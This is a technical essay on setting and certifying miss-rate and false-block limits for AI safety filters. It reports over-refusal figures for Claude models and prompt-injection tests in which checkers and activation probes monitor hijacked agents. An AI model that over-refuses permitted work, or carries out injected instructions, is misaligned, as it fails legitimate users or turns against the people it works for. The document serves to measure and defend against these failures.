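Reports on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 show how much a live system's block rate can depend on which traffic is measured. Its safeguards send some blocked requests to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz informally estimates that the safeguards trigger on about 5% of ordinary queries. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, while the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity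 questions. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic was deliberately conservative at launch. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to allow more benign requests, but the new version still generally triggers on dual-use research, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. Biologists doing such research would still need their own false-block rate.

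Even a low refusal rate on a sensitive test set may come from a few subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's tests, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that these were mainly requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

A deployer can set two limits on false blocks, one for a random sample of live traffic and one for a fixed hard-benign set. The limits are separate because an average of the two false-block rates would describe neither population. The live sample shows how many users the filter affects. The hard set makes versions of the filter easier to compare, and it covers rare but legitimate questions that might appear only a few times in a random sample.

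A hard-benign score should also be reported with a miss rate, because a low refusal rate may simply mean that a model refuses almost nothing. On the *RefusalBench* prompts, 19 models had refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%, and three of them failed to refuse even the 15 control prompts that every model should refuse.

### Input types

If a service accepts images, audio or documents as well as typed text, each input type needs its own cells. A classifier will block nothing in an input type it can't read, so the requirement should list that type as uncovered unless another safeguard handles it.

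Single messages and long conversations also need separate cells. In tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a service gives its model), Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single child-safety requests but behaved appropriately throughout 84% of longer conversations. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the model has many chances to fail in a conversation, but a floor based on single messages wouldn't measure those failures. Coding tools may need separate cells too. On cybersecurity tasks in its coding product, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

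### The classifier alone or the whole system

The example filter misses 110 harmful messages a day. If the main model refuses 80 of them, only 30 get a harmful answer, and the system's miss rate is 3% instead of 11%. But if the model also refuses 0.1% of the 994,005 harmless messages that the filter allowed, it adds about 994 false blocks to the filter's 4,995, and the system's false-block rate rises to 0.6%. An extra layer that can only add refusals cannot raise the miss rate or lower the false-block rate.

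*0%, 45%, or 99%* gives a simple way to separate a guard's refusals from the model's when the guard checks requests first. A blocked request never reaches the model, so no request counts as both a guard block and a model refusal. The evaluator counts the guard's blocks by looking for its fixed refusal text, then uses a judge model to find refusals among the remaining responses. In one test of 100 harmful requests, the guard blocked 28 and the model refused 34, so the guard's share of refusals was 28/62, or 45%. In other test conditions the same guard's share was 0% or 99%, but a normal results table would have described all three conditions the same way. In one comparison, two protected systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 requests, and the guard made 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second.

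Published figures often cover only part of a system. Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through Anthropic's programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the system prompt from the claude.ai chat product. With that prompt, refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In the same kind of test, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests without a system prompt, but Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on 8% of its tasks with the safeguards running. The prompts differ and a fallback is milder than a refusal, but a customer who planned around 0.01% would greatly underestimate how often the safeguards affect benign requests.

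Weidener and colleagues found further evidence that refusals can come from outside the main model. In their tests, 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. The researchers attribute this to how users access the models rather than to the models themselves.

The main floors should apply to the whole system, because that is what users experience. The deployer should also record the classifier's own error rates. Otherwise, if the main model is strong, the deployer could miss a classifier failure until they switch to a weaker model.

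### Equal error rates or a common maximum

When errors fall unevenly on groups, a natural demand is for equal error rates. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro gave this idea a formal definition in 2016, called equalized odds. For any two groups A and B, it requires

P(block | harmful, A) = P(block | harmful, B)

P(block | harmless, A) = P(block | harmless, B)

so every group has the same miss rate and the same false-block rate. A common maximum asks only that no group's rate exceed a stated limit. With a limit of 10%, groups with miss rates of 2% and 9% would both pass, although they would fail equalized odds.

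If the only requirement is equal miss rates across groups, a filter can meet it by getting worse for the better-served group. For example, Qwen3Guard 8B would meet it for English and Arabic if it missed 63.4% of hateful sentences in both. A maximum miss rate of 10% in both languages would reject that filter, but it would still allow a lasting gap below the limit. A deployer that finds the gap unfair can also limit its size.

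But gaps are difficult to measure. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst measured rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 cases they still differed by 4.6. An auditor should compare the observed gap with the gap that chance alone would produce.

A filter can have the same miss rate and false-block rate for every group, although mathematical results on fairness are sometimes taken to mean that no filter can treat groups equally. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova showed that if prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier generally can't have equal miss rates, false-block rates and precision all at once. This follows from the precision formula given earlier. Suppose 0.1% of one group's messages are harmful and 1% of another's, and the example filter has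 the same error rates for both. Its precision is 15.1% for the first group and 64.3% for the second. To lower the second group's precision to 15.1% with the same miss rate, the filter would have to block about 5% of that group's harmless messages instead of 0.5%.

These results still allow a deployer to require equal error rates, or to set a common maximum for each type of error. But the deployer shouldn't also demand equal precision when prevalence differs. A difference in precision alone doesn't show that a filter has unequal error rates.

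### The cost of detail and rules for merging cells

A policy with 12 harm categories, seven languages and four user groups has 12 × 7 × 4 = 336 cells. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in a cell is below 5%, a deployer needs 59 harmful examples, none of them missed (a later section explains why). All 336 cells together need 19,824 examples, or more if the filter misses any. Sabadin and colleagues recommend about 200 cases per cell to detect a group whose error rate is 10 percentage points above a 10% baseline, which would total 67,200 for this policy.

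Live traffic may never supply enough examples. The example service receives 50 weapons requests a day. If 1% of them are in a particular language and 5% of those come from a particular user group, that cell gets one request every 40 days, and collecting 59 would take more than six years. Test writers can write the missing examples, but small variations on one sentence don't count as independent examples. The multilingual test had about 140 implicit-hate sentences per language but only about 20 templates, and the number of templates limited its precision.

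Most deployers will have to merge cells. A sensible starting point is to test each category, each language and each group separately, pooling examples across the other two dimensions. The same example can count toward its category, its language and its group. With 59 examples in each of the 12 categories, the total is 708, which gives about 101 per language and 177 per group if the examples are spread evenly.

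The deployer can then add the combinations that matter most, such as weapons requests in each language. It should keep a combination separate if a miss there could be catastrophic, if it has a different limit, or if earlier tests found a problem. Languages are better to merge if they share a script and have had similar error rates for the same category. Putting every small language into "other" would combine the languages whose error rates are most likely to differ. The deployer should decide what to merge before seeing the results, because otherwise it could hide a high error rate by merging that combination with a better one.

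In some categories, separate results for each language add little. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that the guard model ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. If a deployer's policy forbids that content, the filter fails in every language, and the combined result for all languages would be enough to reject the filter.

Merging cells brings back the hidden failures that separate floors were meant to expose, but the deployer can limit the damage. A merged cell's overall miss rate limits how high the miss rate of each part can be, just as the filter's overall miss rate does for each category. If four equal parts have a combined miss rate of 5%, no part can have a miss rate above 20%. With 28 equal parts, the filter could miss everything in one part and still meet the same 5% limit. It may therefore be acceptable to merge a few cells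 but not dozens.

A small check of each original cell within a merged cell can also detect a severe failure, though it can't show that the original cell meets its floor. Ten harmful examples from each of the 336 original cells would take 3,360 examples. The deployer should flag any cell where the filter misses at least three of the ten, and collect more examples there. If the filter's true miss rate in a cell is 50%, the chance of flagging it is about 95%. At a 5% miss rate the chance is about 1%, so if every cell had that rate, around four would be flagged by mistake. The check is much weaker for moderate failures, and would flag a cell with a 20% miss rate only about a third of the time.

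## Deciding how strict each floor should be

Every cell on the deployer's list needs two numbers, the highest acceptable miss rate and the highest acceptable false-block rate. A deployer can set them by weighting each type of error according to how serious it is, which statisticians call cost-sensitive learning. Or it can cap one error rate and minimize the other. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for hypothesis testing.

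### Weighing the costs

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_block, where c_block is the cost of blocking a harmless message. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_block < p × c_miss

Adding p × c_block to both sides gives c_block < p × (c_block + c_miss), so the filter should block when

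p > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

Provost and Fawcett start from the same inequality in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, and Feng and colleagues give the threshold in this form. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false block. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1%, and if a miss is 999 times as bad, it is 0.1%. At that last ratio, the filter should block a message even if 998 of every 1,000 messages like it are harmless.

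Many deployers never choose a ratio. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages, reports that the usual practice is to block at a score of 0.5. If scores were true probabilities, that threshold would treat the two errors as equally bad. The researchers varied the threshold for three classifiers, and two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their highest F1 at around 0.1.

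Scores often aren't true probabilities, however. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) measured the average gap between a classifier's scores and the actual share of harmful items. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, the gap was 0.085 on one moderation set, 0.277 on another and 0.474 on a set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. Simple ways of choosing a threshold, such as setting it equal to the risk limit, broke the limit in about half of the settings tested. Scores that are accurate on a half-harmful test set will also be far too high on live traffic, where far fewer items are harmful. A deployer therefore needs labelled data to find the score that corresponds to a probability of 0.1%.

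But it doesn't need an exact cost ratio. The next table compares four options for the example service: no filter, the current filter, the more cautious filter described earlier (which misses 30% of harmful messages and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones), and blocking everything.

| A miss is as bad as | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.7 false blocks | No filter |
| 0.7 to 24 false blocks | Cautious filter |
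| 24 to about 9,000 false blocks | Present filter |
| More than about 9,000 false blocks | Block everything |

Two managers should choose the same filter even if one thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block and the other thinks it is 5,000 times as bad. Provost and Fawcett recommend checking whether the same classifier stays best across a range of estimates. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed case costs $200 to $250. The same classifier is best across the whole range, with only small changes to its threshold.

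The method is unreliable for the last row. The expected harm from missing a weapons request is the chance that it leads to a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the catastrophe, and nobody knows either to within a factor of ten. If the chance is one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the expected harm is a hundred times as high. Depending on which guess the deployer uses, the formula could support keeping the present filter or closing the service.

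### Capping one error

The Neyman–Pearson approach avoids this guess. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, describe it as minimising one error subject to an upper limit on the other, with the user choosing the limit. For a safety filter, that could mean

minimise the false-block rate, subject to miss rate ≤ 5%

or the reverse, with the limit on false blocks. Medicine has used this form for decades. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, explains that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to turn into costs, so clinical practice fixes the accuracy for one class of patients and then does as well as it can on the other. Feng and colleagues add that it can be "difficult or immoral" to assign the costs at all. A cap is also easier to audit, since the auditor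 can check a 5% limit without agreeing with anyone about the value of a miss.

The number still needs a basis. *Gate AI* limits false alarms to 1% because, according to operators, people start ignoring or bypassing a detector above roughly that rate. That reasoning is sensible for a tool whose users see every alert, but it wouldn't apply to the example service, where a 1% rate would block 9,990 harmless messages a day and no single person would see them all.

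A cap also needs a unit, such as an item or a task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly false alarms add up over a task. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, a 5% false-alarm rate per item becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per task, and with 20 chances it becomes 64%. At the example service, a 0.5% false-block rate per message gives someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day about a 9.5% chance of at least one block that day, if the blocks are independent.

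The deployer also has to cap the right quantity. Messoudi and Mansar limit the share of allowed items that are harmful. That limit is demanding on their test sets, where 44% to 67% of moderation and safety items were harmful. At the example service, only 0.1% of messages are harmful, so a filter that blocks nothing would easily meet a 5% limit of this kind. It would fail a limit on the miss rate, because it misses every harmful message.

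### What a cap costs on the other side

The main objection to caps is that meeting a limit on misses can cause many false blocks, and the limit doesn't show how many. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example. An AI agent with 7 billion parameters worked through 949 tasks while an attacker tried to hijack it with prompt injections. Without a safeguard, 45 attacks succeeded (4.7%). When a small model checked each action before the agent took it, only 4 succeeded (0.4%), but the checker blocked 78% of all actions. The share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of 560 tasks, no attack had succeeded even without the checker, and completion still fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

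These figures amount to about 70 lost tasks for 41 attacks stopped, or fewer than two tasks per attack, but every task in the test was under attack. If only one task in a thousand were, and the checker did the same damage to the others, about 1,700 tasks would be lost for each attack stopped. A deployer who looked only at the fall from 4.7% to 0.4% would not know this.

The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests, because every cap implies a cost ratio. Call the likelihood ratio of a message its probability among harmful messages divided by its probability among harmless ones. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule under a cap is to block when this ratio exceeds some cut-off. The cost rule leads to a cut-off on the same ratio:

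likelihood ratio > (c_block / c_miss) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

So a deployer who tightens a cap on misses is in effect giving each miss more weight. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this link to handle caps on several classes at once.

A deployer can work out the implied cost from the filter's own results. Suppose the example filter has a separate score for self-harm, and a test at four thresholds gives these results for the 250 self-harm messages and 999,000 harmless messages a day:

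| Threshold | Miss rate | Missed a day | False-block rate | False blocks a day | Extra false blocks per extra message caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 20% | 50 | 0.05% | 500 | – |
| High (present) | 10% | 25 | 0.15% | 1,499 | 40 |
| Low | 2% | 5 | 0.75% | 7,493 | 300 |
| Very low | 0.4% | 1 | 5% | 49,950 | 10,600 |

If a missed self-harm message is 999 times as bad as a false block, the low threshold is the right one. Moving down to it adds 300 false blocks for each extra message caught, which is below the limit of 999, but the next step down adds 10,600. A 1% cap on misses would require the deployer to go further than the low threshold, and it might not accept that many extra false blocks if it saw the figures in the table's last column.

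For most cells, a cap is the better written requirement, because it can be checked and doesn't depend on a guess about catastrophes. But the deployer should calculate the trade-off a cap implies before setting the number. If nobody on the team is willing to defend that trade-off, the cap is probably wrong.

### How the consequence of a block changes the floor

So far a block has meant a refusal. A filter can also show a warning, send the message to a human reviewer or use a fallback, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5. These cost a harmless user less, but they may also prevent less harm. If a consequence costs a harmless user c and prevents a share s of the harm, the derivation above gives

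p > c / (c + s × c_miss)

The next table uses invented values, with a weight of 1 for refusing a harmless request and 999 for a miss.

| Consequence | Cost to a harmless user | Share of harm prevented | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 100% | 0.10% |
| Human review before an answer | 0.5 | 95% | 0.05% |
| Fallback to a weaker model | 0.2 | 90% | 0.02% |
| Warning, then the normal answer | 0.05 | 20% | 0.03% |

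With a fallback, the filter can act on messages about a fifth as likely to be harmful as those it would refuse, so the deployer can set a lower limit on misses and a higher one on false blocks. Human review also costs the company money, and c should include that cost. If a user clicks through a warning and still gets the harmful answer, the message should count as a miss. Otherwise, the deployer could meet any limit on misses by warning everyone.

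OpenAI's system for estimating ChatGPT users' ages follows the same reasoning. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says that when the company isn't confident about someone's age, it will default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT and let adults correct the mistake. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult placed in that version keeps their account, gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and no longer has the teen protections after verifying. Because the error is reversible, OpenAI can accept treating more adults as minors in order to treat fewer minors as adults.

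Reversible errors still burden users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults in teen mode were frustrated because they saw verification as an invasion of privacy. The deployer should include that burden in c_block even when the block can be corrected.

Some consequences are harsher than a refusal. ChatGPT's teen version can alert a parent when a child may be in serious danger, and a false alert could expose a private conversation. That is a reason to require more certainty before alerting a parent, but missing a real danger is also very serious. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes testers who posed as teenagers and talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert. The tests don't show whether OpenAI had set a high threshold or the classifier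 had failed to recognise the danger. A deployer could reduce the conflict between false alerts and misses by setting a low threshold for showing the teenager a helpline and a higher one for contacting a parent.

### Daily counts and review capacity

At the example service, the difference between rates of 0.5% and 0.75% is about 2,500 people a day, or fewer if the same people are blocked repeatedly. Converting each limit into a daily count makes the limit easier to judge and shows whether the company has enough staff to meet it.

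If reviewers can check K messages a day, the filter's flags have to satisfy

recall × harmful messages + false-block rate × harmless messages ≤ K

Provost and Fawcett use this constraint for any team that can process only a fixed number of cases. Suppose the example service has three reviewers who can each check 400 messages a day, so K is 1,200. The filter now blocks 5,885 messages a day, and checking them all would take 15 reviewers. For three reviewers to check every block at the current recall, the service would have to cut its false-block rate from 0.5% to (1,200 − 890) / 999,000, or about 0.03%.

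Reviewing only weapons flags is realistic. There are 50 weapons requests a day, and a false-block limit of 0.1% would add at most 999 harmless messages, for a total of 1,049. That leaves room for about 150 more on a busy day. The limit would need to be reconsidered if the service grew, because at a fixed rate, doubling the traffic would double the flags for the same number of reviewers.

### Checking whether the filter can meet both floors

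A filter may have no threshold that meets both the limit on false blocks and the limit on misses. A deployer can check this on the ROC curve by drawing a vertical line at the highest acceptable false-block rate and reading the recall where it meets the curve. The two limits are compatible if the miss rate, which is one minus that recall, is no higher than the limit on misses.

Suppose the example service wants to miss at most 5% of self-harm messages and block at most 0.2% of harmless ones. Linear interpolation between the four tested thresholds gives a miss rate of about 9% at a false-block rate of 0.2%, and a false-block rate of about 0.5% at a miss rate of 5%. The present classifier can't meet both limits at any threshold, unless its error rates between the tested thresholds are much lower than these estimates.

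The area under the curve can't replace this check. Gao tested a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction. Its area under the curve was 0.922, which most people would call good. At the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. That is strong evidence that the monitor was of little use at that threshold, although Gao treats the sample as too small because the plan required at least 40 such cases.

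Ray recommends stating the target as a point on the curve, for example a miss rate of at most 5% with at most 10% false blocks. Llama Guard 3 8B, tested as an off-the-shelf safety classifier, fell short of that target on two sets of items:

| Test set | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 curated agent actions, harmful and harmless | 85% | 15% | 9% |
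| AgentDojo, with 35 injected goals and 97 ordinary user tasks | 54% | 46% | 10% |

The false-block rates are almost the same, so a deployer who tested only harmless items would not learn that the filter misses three times as many violations in the second set. Ray attributes the extra misses to the classifier's list of harmful content, which only partly covers the rules an agent has to follow. For instance, an instruction to send money to a new account may contain nothing offensive.

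With only 35 injected goals, the margin of error around 54% is about 17 points either way. Even the favourable end of that range leaves a miss rate of nearly 30%. The classifier was also given the goals as bare instructions, without the surrounding conversation that might have shown where they came from. Ray used the classifier's own "safe" or "unsafe" output, so there was no threshold to adjust and the result is a single point instead of a curve.

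For agents, passing the check on a fixed test set isn't enough, because blocking an action can change what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a checker. The attack succeeded only without the checker in 34 tasks, but only with it in 5.

### What to do when the floors conflict

**A better classifier** can make a strict limit practical, even if its ranking is only slightly better. On Ray's curated actions, with a target miss rate of 10%, a model with an area under the curve of 0.92 blocked 58% of harmless actions, while one with 0.98 blocked 3%. Moving the threshold or adding a wrapper can't achieve this if the information stays the same, because no rule can beat the best trade-off between misses and false blocks which that information allows. Giving the classifier more context may help. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which the agent's action was the same and the only difference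 was whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. Without that context, no model could do better than chance. With it, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised action as riskier in about 97% of pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56%, counting ties as half.

More test data can help too. Ray's Gemma-2-9B classifier blocked 78% of harmless AgentDojo tasks at a target miss rate of 10%, but its measured miss rate was 1%. The procedure had to be much stricter than the target because so few violations were available for setting the threshold. For the same reason, all 23 classifiers in the study blocked everything at a 5% target.

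If many of the false blocks for self-harm come from song lyrics and news stories, the deployer could **narrow the category** to people who may be at risk themselves and requests for methods. This changes the policy as well as the measurement, so the deployer would need to move any harmful content that drops out to another category or explicitly decide to allow it.

**A softer consequence can allow a looser limit.** The example service could respond to suspected self-harm messages with a carefully worded answer and helpline details instead of refusing. This would burden a harmless user much less than a refusal, so the service could reasonably accept a false-flag rate of 1% instead of 0.2%. The low threshold, with 2% misses and 0.75% false flags, would then satisfy both limits.

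**Adding a human reviewer** works for weapons, as the count above shows. For self-harm at the low threshold, reviewers would have to check about 7,700 messages a day, which would take 20 people. Someone in crisis also shouldn't have to wait in a queue.

**Not launching.** In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely paused its planned "adult mode", a version of ChatGPT for erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's age check mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users under 18. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors could have reached the feature. OpenAI had other reasons to stop as well. Its well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors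 revolt* (2026) also describes resistance from staff and investors. But a 12% miss rate with no acceptable fix would be a good reason on its own not to launch. Messoudi and Mansar's method returns "non-deployment" when no threshold qualifies.

A deployer can also relax a limit, but it should do so only if it now judges the errors to be less serious than it first thought, and it should record why. Relaxing a limit only because the filter failed to meet it defeats the purpose of having a floor.

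### A filled-in requirement table

The table at the end of this section combines these choices for the example service. The harassment limits leave some room above the present miss rate of 5% and false-block rate of 0.3%. The self-harm limits assume the softer consequence and the low threshold. The weapons limits are the strictest on misses, and the present filter fails them because it misses every weapons request. The service needs a new weapons classifier to meet its own requirement.

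The weapons category has a second false-block limit, for the 2,000 legitimate questions a day about pathogens, toxins and explosives. The filter now blocks 20% of these questions, and the limit is 10%. Without this second limit, the service could meet the 0.1% limit while blocking almost half of them.

The confidence level is higher for weapons because wrongly approving a bad filter would do more damage there. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to releasing an AI model. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the evidence has to bring those odds down to 1 in 100. That takes at least 915 tests if the harm occurs once in 100 attempts, but 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000. A deployer should therefore check that it can run enough tests before it promises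 a very low miss rate at a very high confidence level.

Each row has an owner, who approves changes to the limits and must act if the filter breaks one. The same person is responsible for both types of error in a category, because someone responsible only for misses could reduce them by blocking more harmless messages. The final row limits the total number of wrongful refusals, which could otherwise grow as the service adds categories. All limits apply to the whole system, and the miss limits also apply separately in each supported language.

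| Category | Highest miss rate | Highest false-block rate | Population | Confidence level | Consequence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10% (70 a day) | 0.4% (3,996 a day) | Misses: harassing messages from live traffic. False blocks: random sample of harmless live traffic | 95% | Refusal, with a way to appeal | Head of trust and safety |
| Self-harm | 5% (about 12 a day) | 1% (9,990 a day) | Misses: live messages plus examples written with clinicians. False blocks: random sample of harmless live traffic | 95% | Careful answer with helpline details, no refusal | Clinical safety lead |
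| Weapons | 2% (1 a day) | 0.1% (999 a day), and 10% of legitimate questions on these subjects (200 a day) | Misses: live requests plus examples written by specialists. False blocks: random sample of harmless live traffic, and a fixed set of legitimate questions | 99% | Immediate refusal; a reviewer checks it within a day and lifts it if wrong | Head of security |
| All refusals | No overall limit; the category limits apply | 0.5% (4,995 a day) | Random sample of harmless live traffic | 95% | As above | Head of product |

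## Choosing thresholds that meet the floors

The requirement table sets a maximum miss rate and a maximum false-block rate for each category. To meet these limits, the deployer has to choose a threshold for each score using a calibration set of labelled examples held back from training. If the deployer picks the threshold at which the miss rate on these examples equals the limit, there is about a 50% chance that the miss rate on new messages will exceed it.

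### Why matching the limit isn't enough

Suppose the example service has 200 labelled self-harm messages and a miss limit of 5%. It raises the threshold until the filter misses 10 of the 200, which is exactly 5%. The same threshold will miss more than 5% of future self-harm messages if these 200 happen to score higher than usual, and less than 5% if they happen to score lower. The two outcomes are about equally likely, and the exact chance of exceeding the limit with 200 examples is 58%.

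In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used a simulation to show that a threshold can meet an error limit on the sample data while its true error exceeds that limit. They drew 1,000 data sets from two known bell curves, which let them calculate the true error rate of any threshold. For each data set, they chose the threshold that kept the observed error at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error below 5%. Cross-validation, here averaging the observed error over five parts of the data, did no better.

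With a larger calibration set, the true miss rate exceeds 5% by less, but almost as often. With 20,000 examples, it would be very close to 5% but still above it about half the time.

### The umbrella algorithm

To stay below the limit with high confidence, the deployer has to allow fewer misses during calibration than the limit suggests. Tong and colleagues worked out how many fewer. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. It controls the error rate for one class of items, which here is harmful content. (In their version the protected class has the low scores, so the steps below are a mirror image.)

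Let α be the highest acceptable miss rate, and let δ be the highest acceptable chance of choosing a threshold whose miss rate exceeds α. A confidence level of 95% means δ = 5%.

1. Set aside n harmful examples that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them with the finished classifier, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, calculate the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most k − 1.
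4. Find the largest k for which this probability is no more than δ.
5. Block every message that scores at or above the k-th lowest score.

To see why this works, imagine the ideal threshold, below which exactly 5% of all harmful messages fall. The chosen threshold breaks the limit only if it lies above the ideal one. For that to happen, at most k − 1 of the n examples can have fallen below the ideal threshold. Each example falls below it with probability α, so the number that do is binomial, and

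P(true miss rate > α) ≤ Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

The argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is or how its scores are distributed. A poor classifier will also meet the miss limit, but it will block many more harmless messages, because the algorithm doesn't limit that error.

The strictest choice is k = 1, where the filter catches every calibration example. The sum then has one term, (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be no more than δ. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − α) is negative, gives the minimum sample:

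n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, this is 58.4, so the deployer needs 59 harmful examples. With 58, the deployer could not use this method to show that any threshold meets the limit, even one that catches all 58. The example service needs at least 29 examples for harassment (10% at 95% confidence), 59 for self-harm and 228 for weapons (2% at 99%).

With the 200 self-harm examples, the binomial probability of at most four misses is 2.6% and of at most five is 6.2%, so the largest allowed k is 5. The service sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and misses 4 of the 200 examples (2%) instead of 10.

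That margin increases false blocks, and a smaller calibration set requires a larger margin. The next table applies the 5% limit to calibration sets of three sizes. The last column estimates false flags by interpolating between the self-harm thresholds the service tested earlier.

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed in calibration | Average true miss rate | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
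| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | about 1.6% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | about 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | about 0.6% |

The service's limit on false flags for self-harm is 1%. With the minimum sample, the service would probably meet the miss limit but exceed the false-flag limit, because one unusually mild example could lower the threshold a lot. With 200 examples, it would probably meet both. The minimum is enough to certify a miss rate, but it's a poor target when planning how much data to collect.

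The same steps work for false blocks, using harmless examples and the upper end of their scores. Checking the weapons limit of 0.1% at 99% confidence takes at least 4,603 harmless messages, which are much easier to find than harmful ones.

### Correcting for many categories

A 95% confidence level applies to one category. If a deployer certifies 12 categories at 95% each, using a separate set of examples for each, the chance that all 12 thresholds meet their limits could be as low as 0.95¹², or about 54%.

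The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of categories. The chance that at least one threshold fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so if each of 12 thresholds has at most a 5%/12 chance of failing, the chance that any fails is at most 5%. The minimum sample becomes log(0.05/12) / log(0.95) = 106.8, or 107 examples per category. The 12 categories together need 1,284 examples, compared with 708 without the correction.

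The requirement grows slowly because it is logarithmic. For the 336-cell policy discussed earlier, the correction raises the minimum from 59 to 172 per cell.

The deployer should decide beforehand whether it needs a joint guarantee that all the limits hold at once. The example service's table sets confidence levels of 95%, 95% and 99% for its three miss limits, so the chance that at least one doesn't hold could be as high as 11%, which is too high to claim 95% confidence for the whole table.

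### Guarantees on average

Conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for misses, comes down to adding one imaginary example that the filter misses. The deployer then picks the highest threshold for which

(misses in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the next harmful message comes from the same source as the n calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. With the threshold at the k-th lowest calibration score, the classifier therefore misses that message with probability at most k/(n + 1). For a 5% limit, the rule works with as few as 19 examples.

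However, that probability is an average over all the calibration sets the deployer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp area missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

With 200 examples and a 5% limit, the rules compare as follows:

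| Rule | Misses allowed among 200 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the limit | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Umbrella algorithm | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Umbrella algorithm, 12 categories | 2 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

A service that recalibrates every week might reasonably accept the conformal rule, since weeks above the limit would balance weeks below it. An auditor who has to approve one filter with one threshold should not accept it, because that filter has a 45% chance of exceeding its limit. The floors in the requirement table come with confidence levels, so meeting them requires the umbrella algorithm or something equally strict.

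Conformal risk control has an advantage when errors are partial. If a filter removes harmful passages from long documents, for instance, the method can limit the average share of harmful text that gets through. It requires that the error never grow as the threshold becomes stricter, which is true of the miss rate. Precision doesn't meet this condition, so a deployer can't use the method to guarantee a minimum precision.

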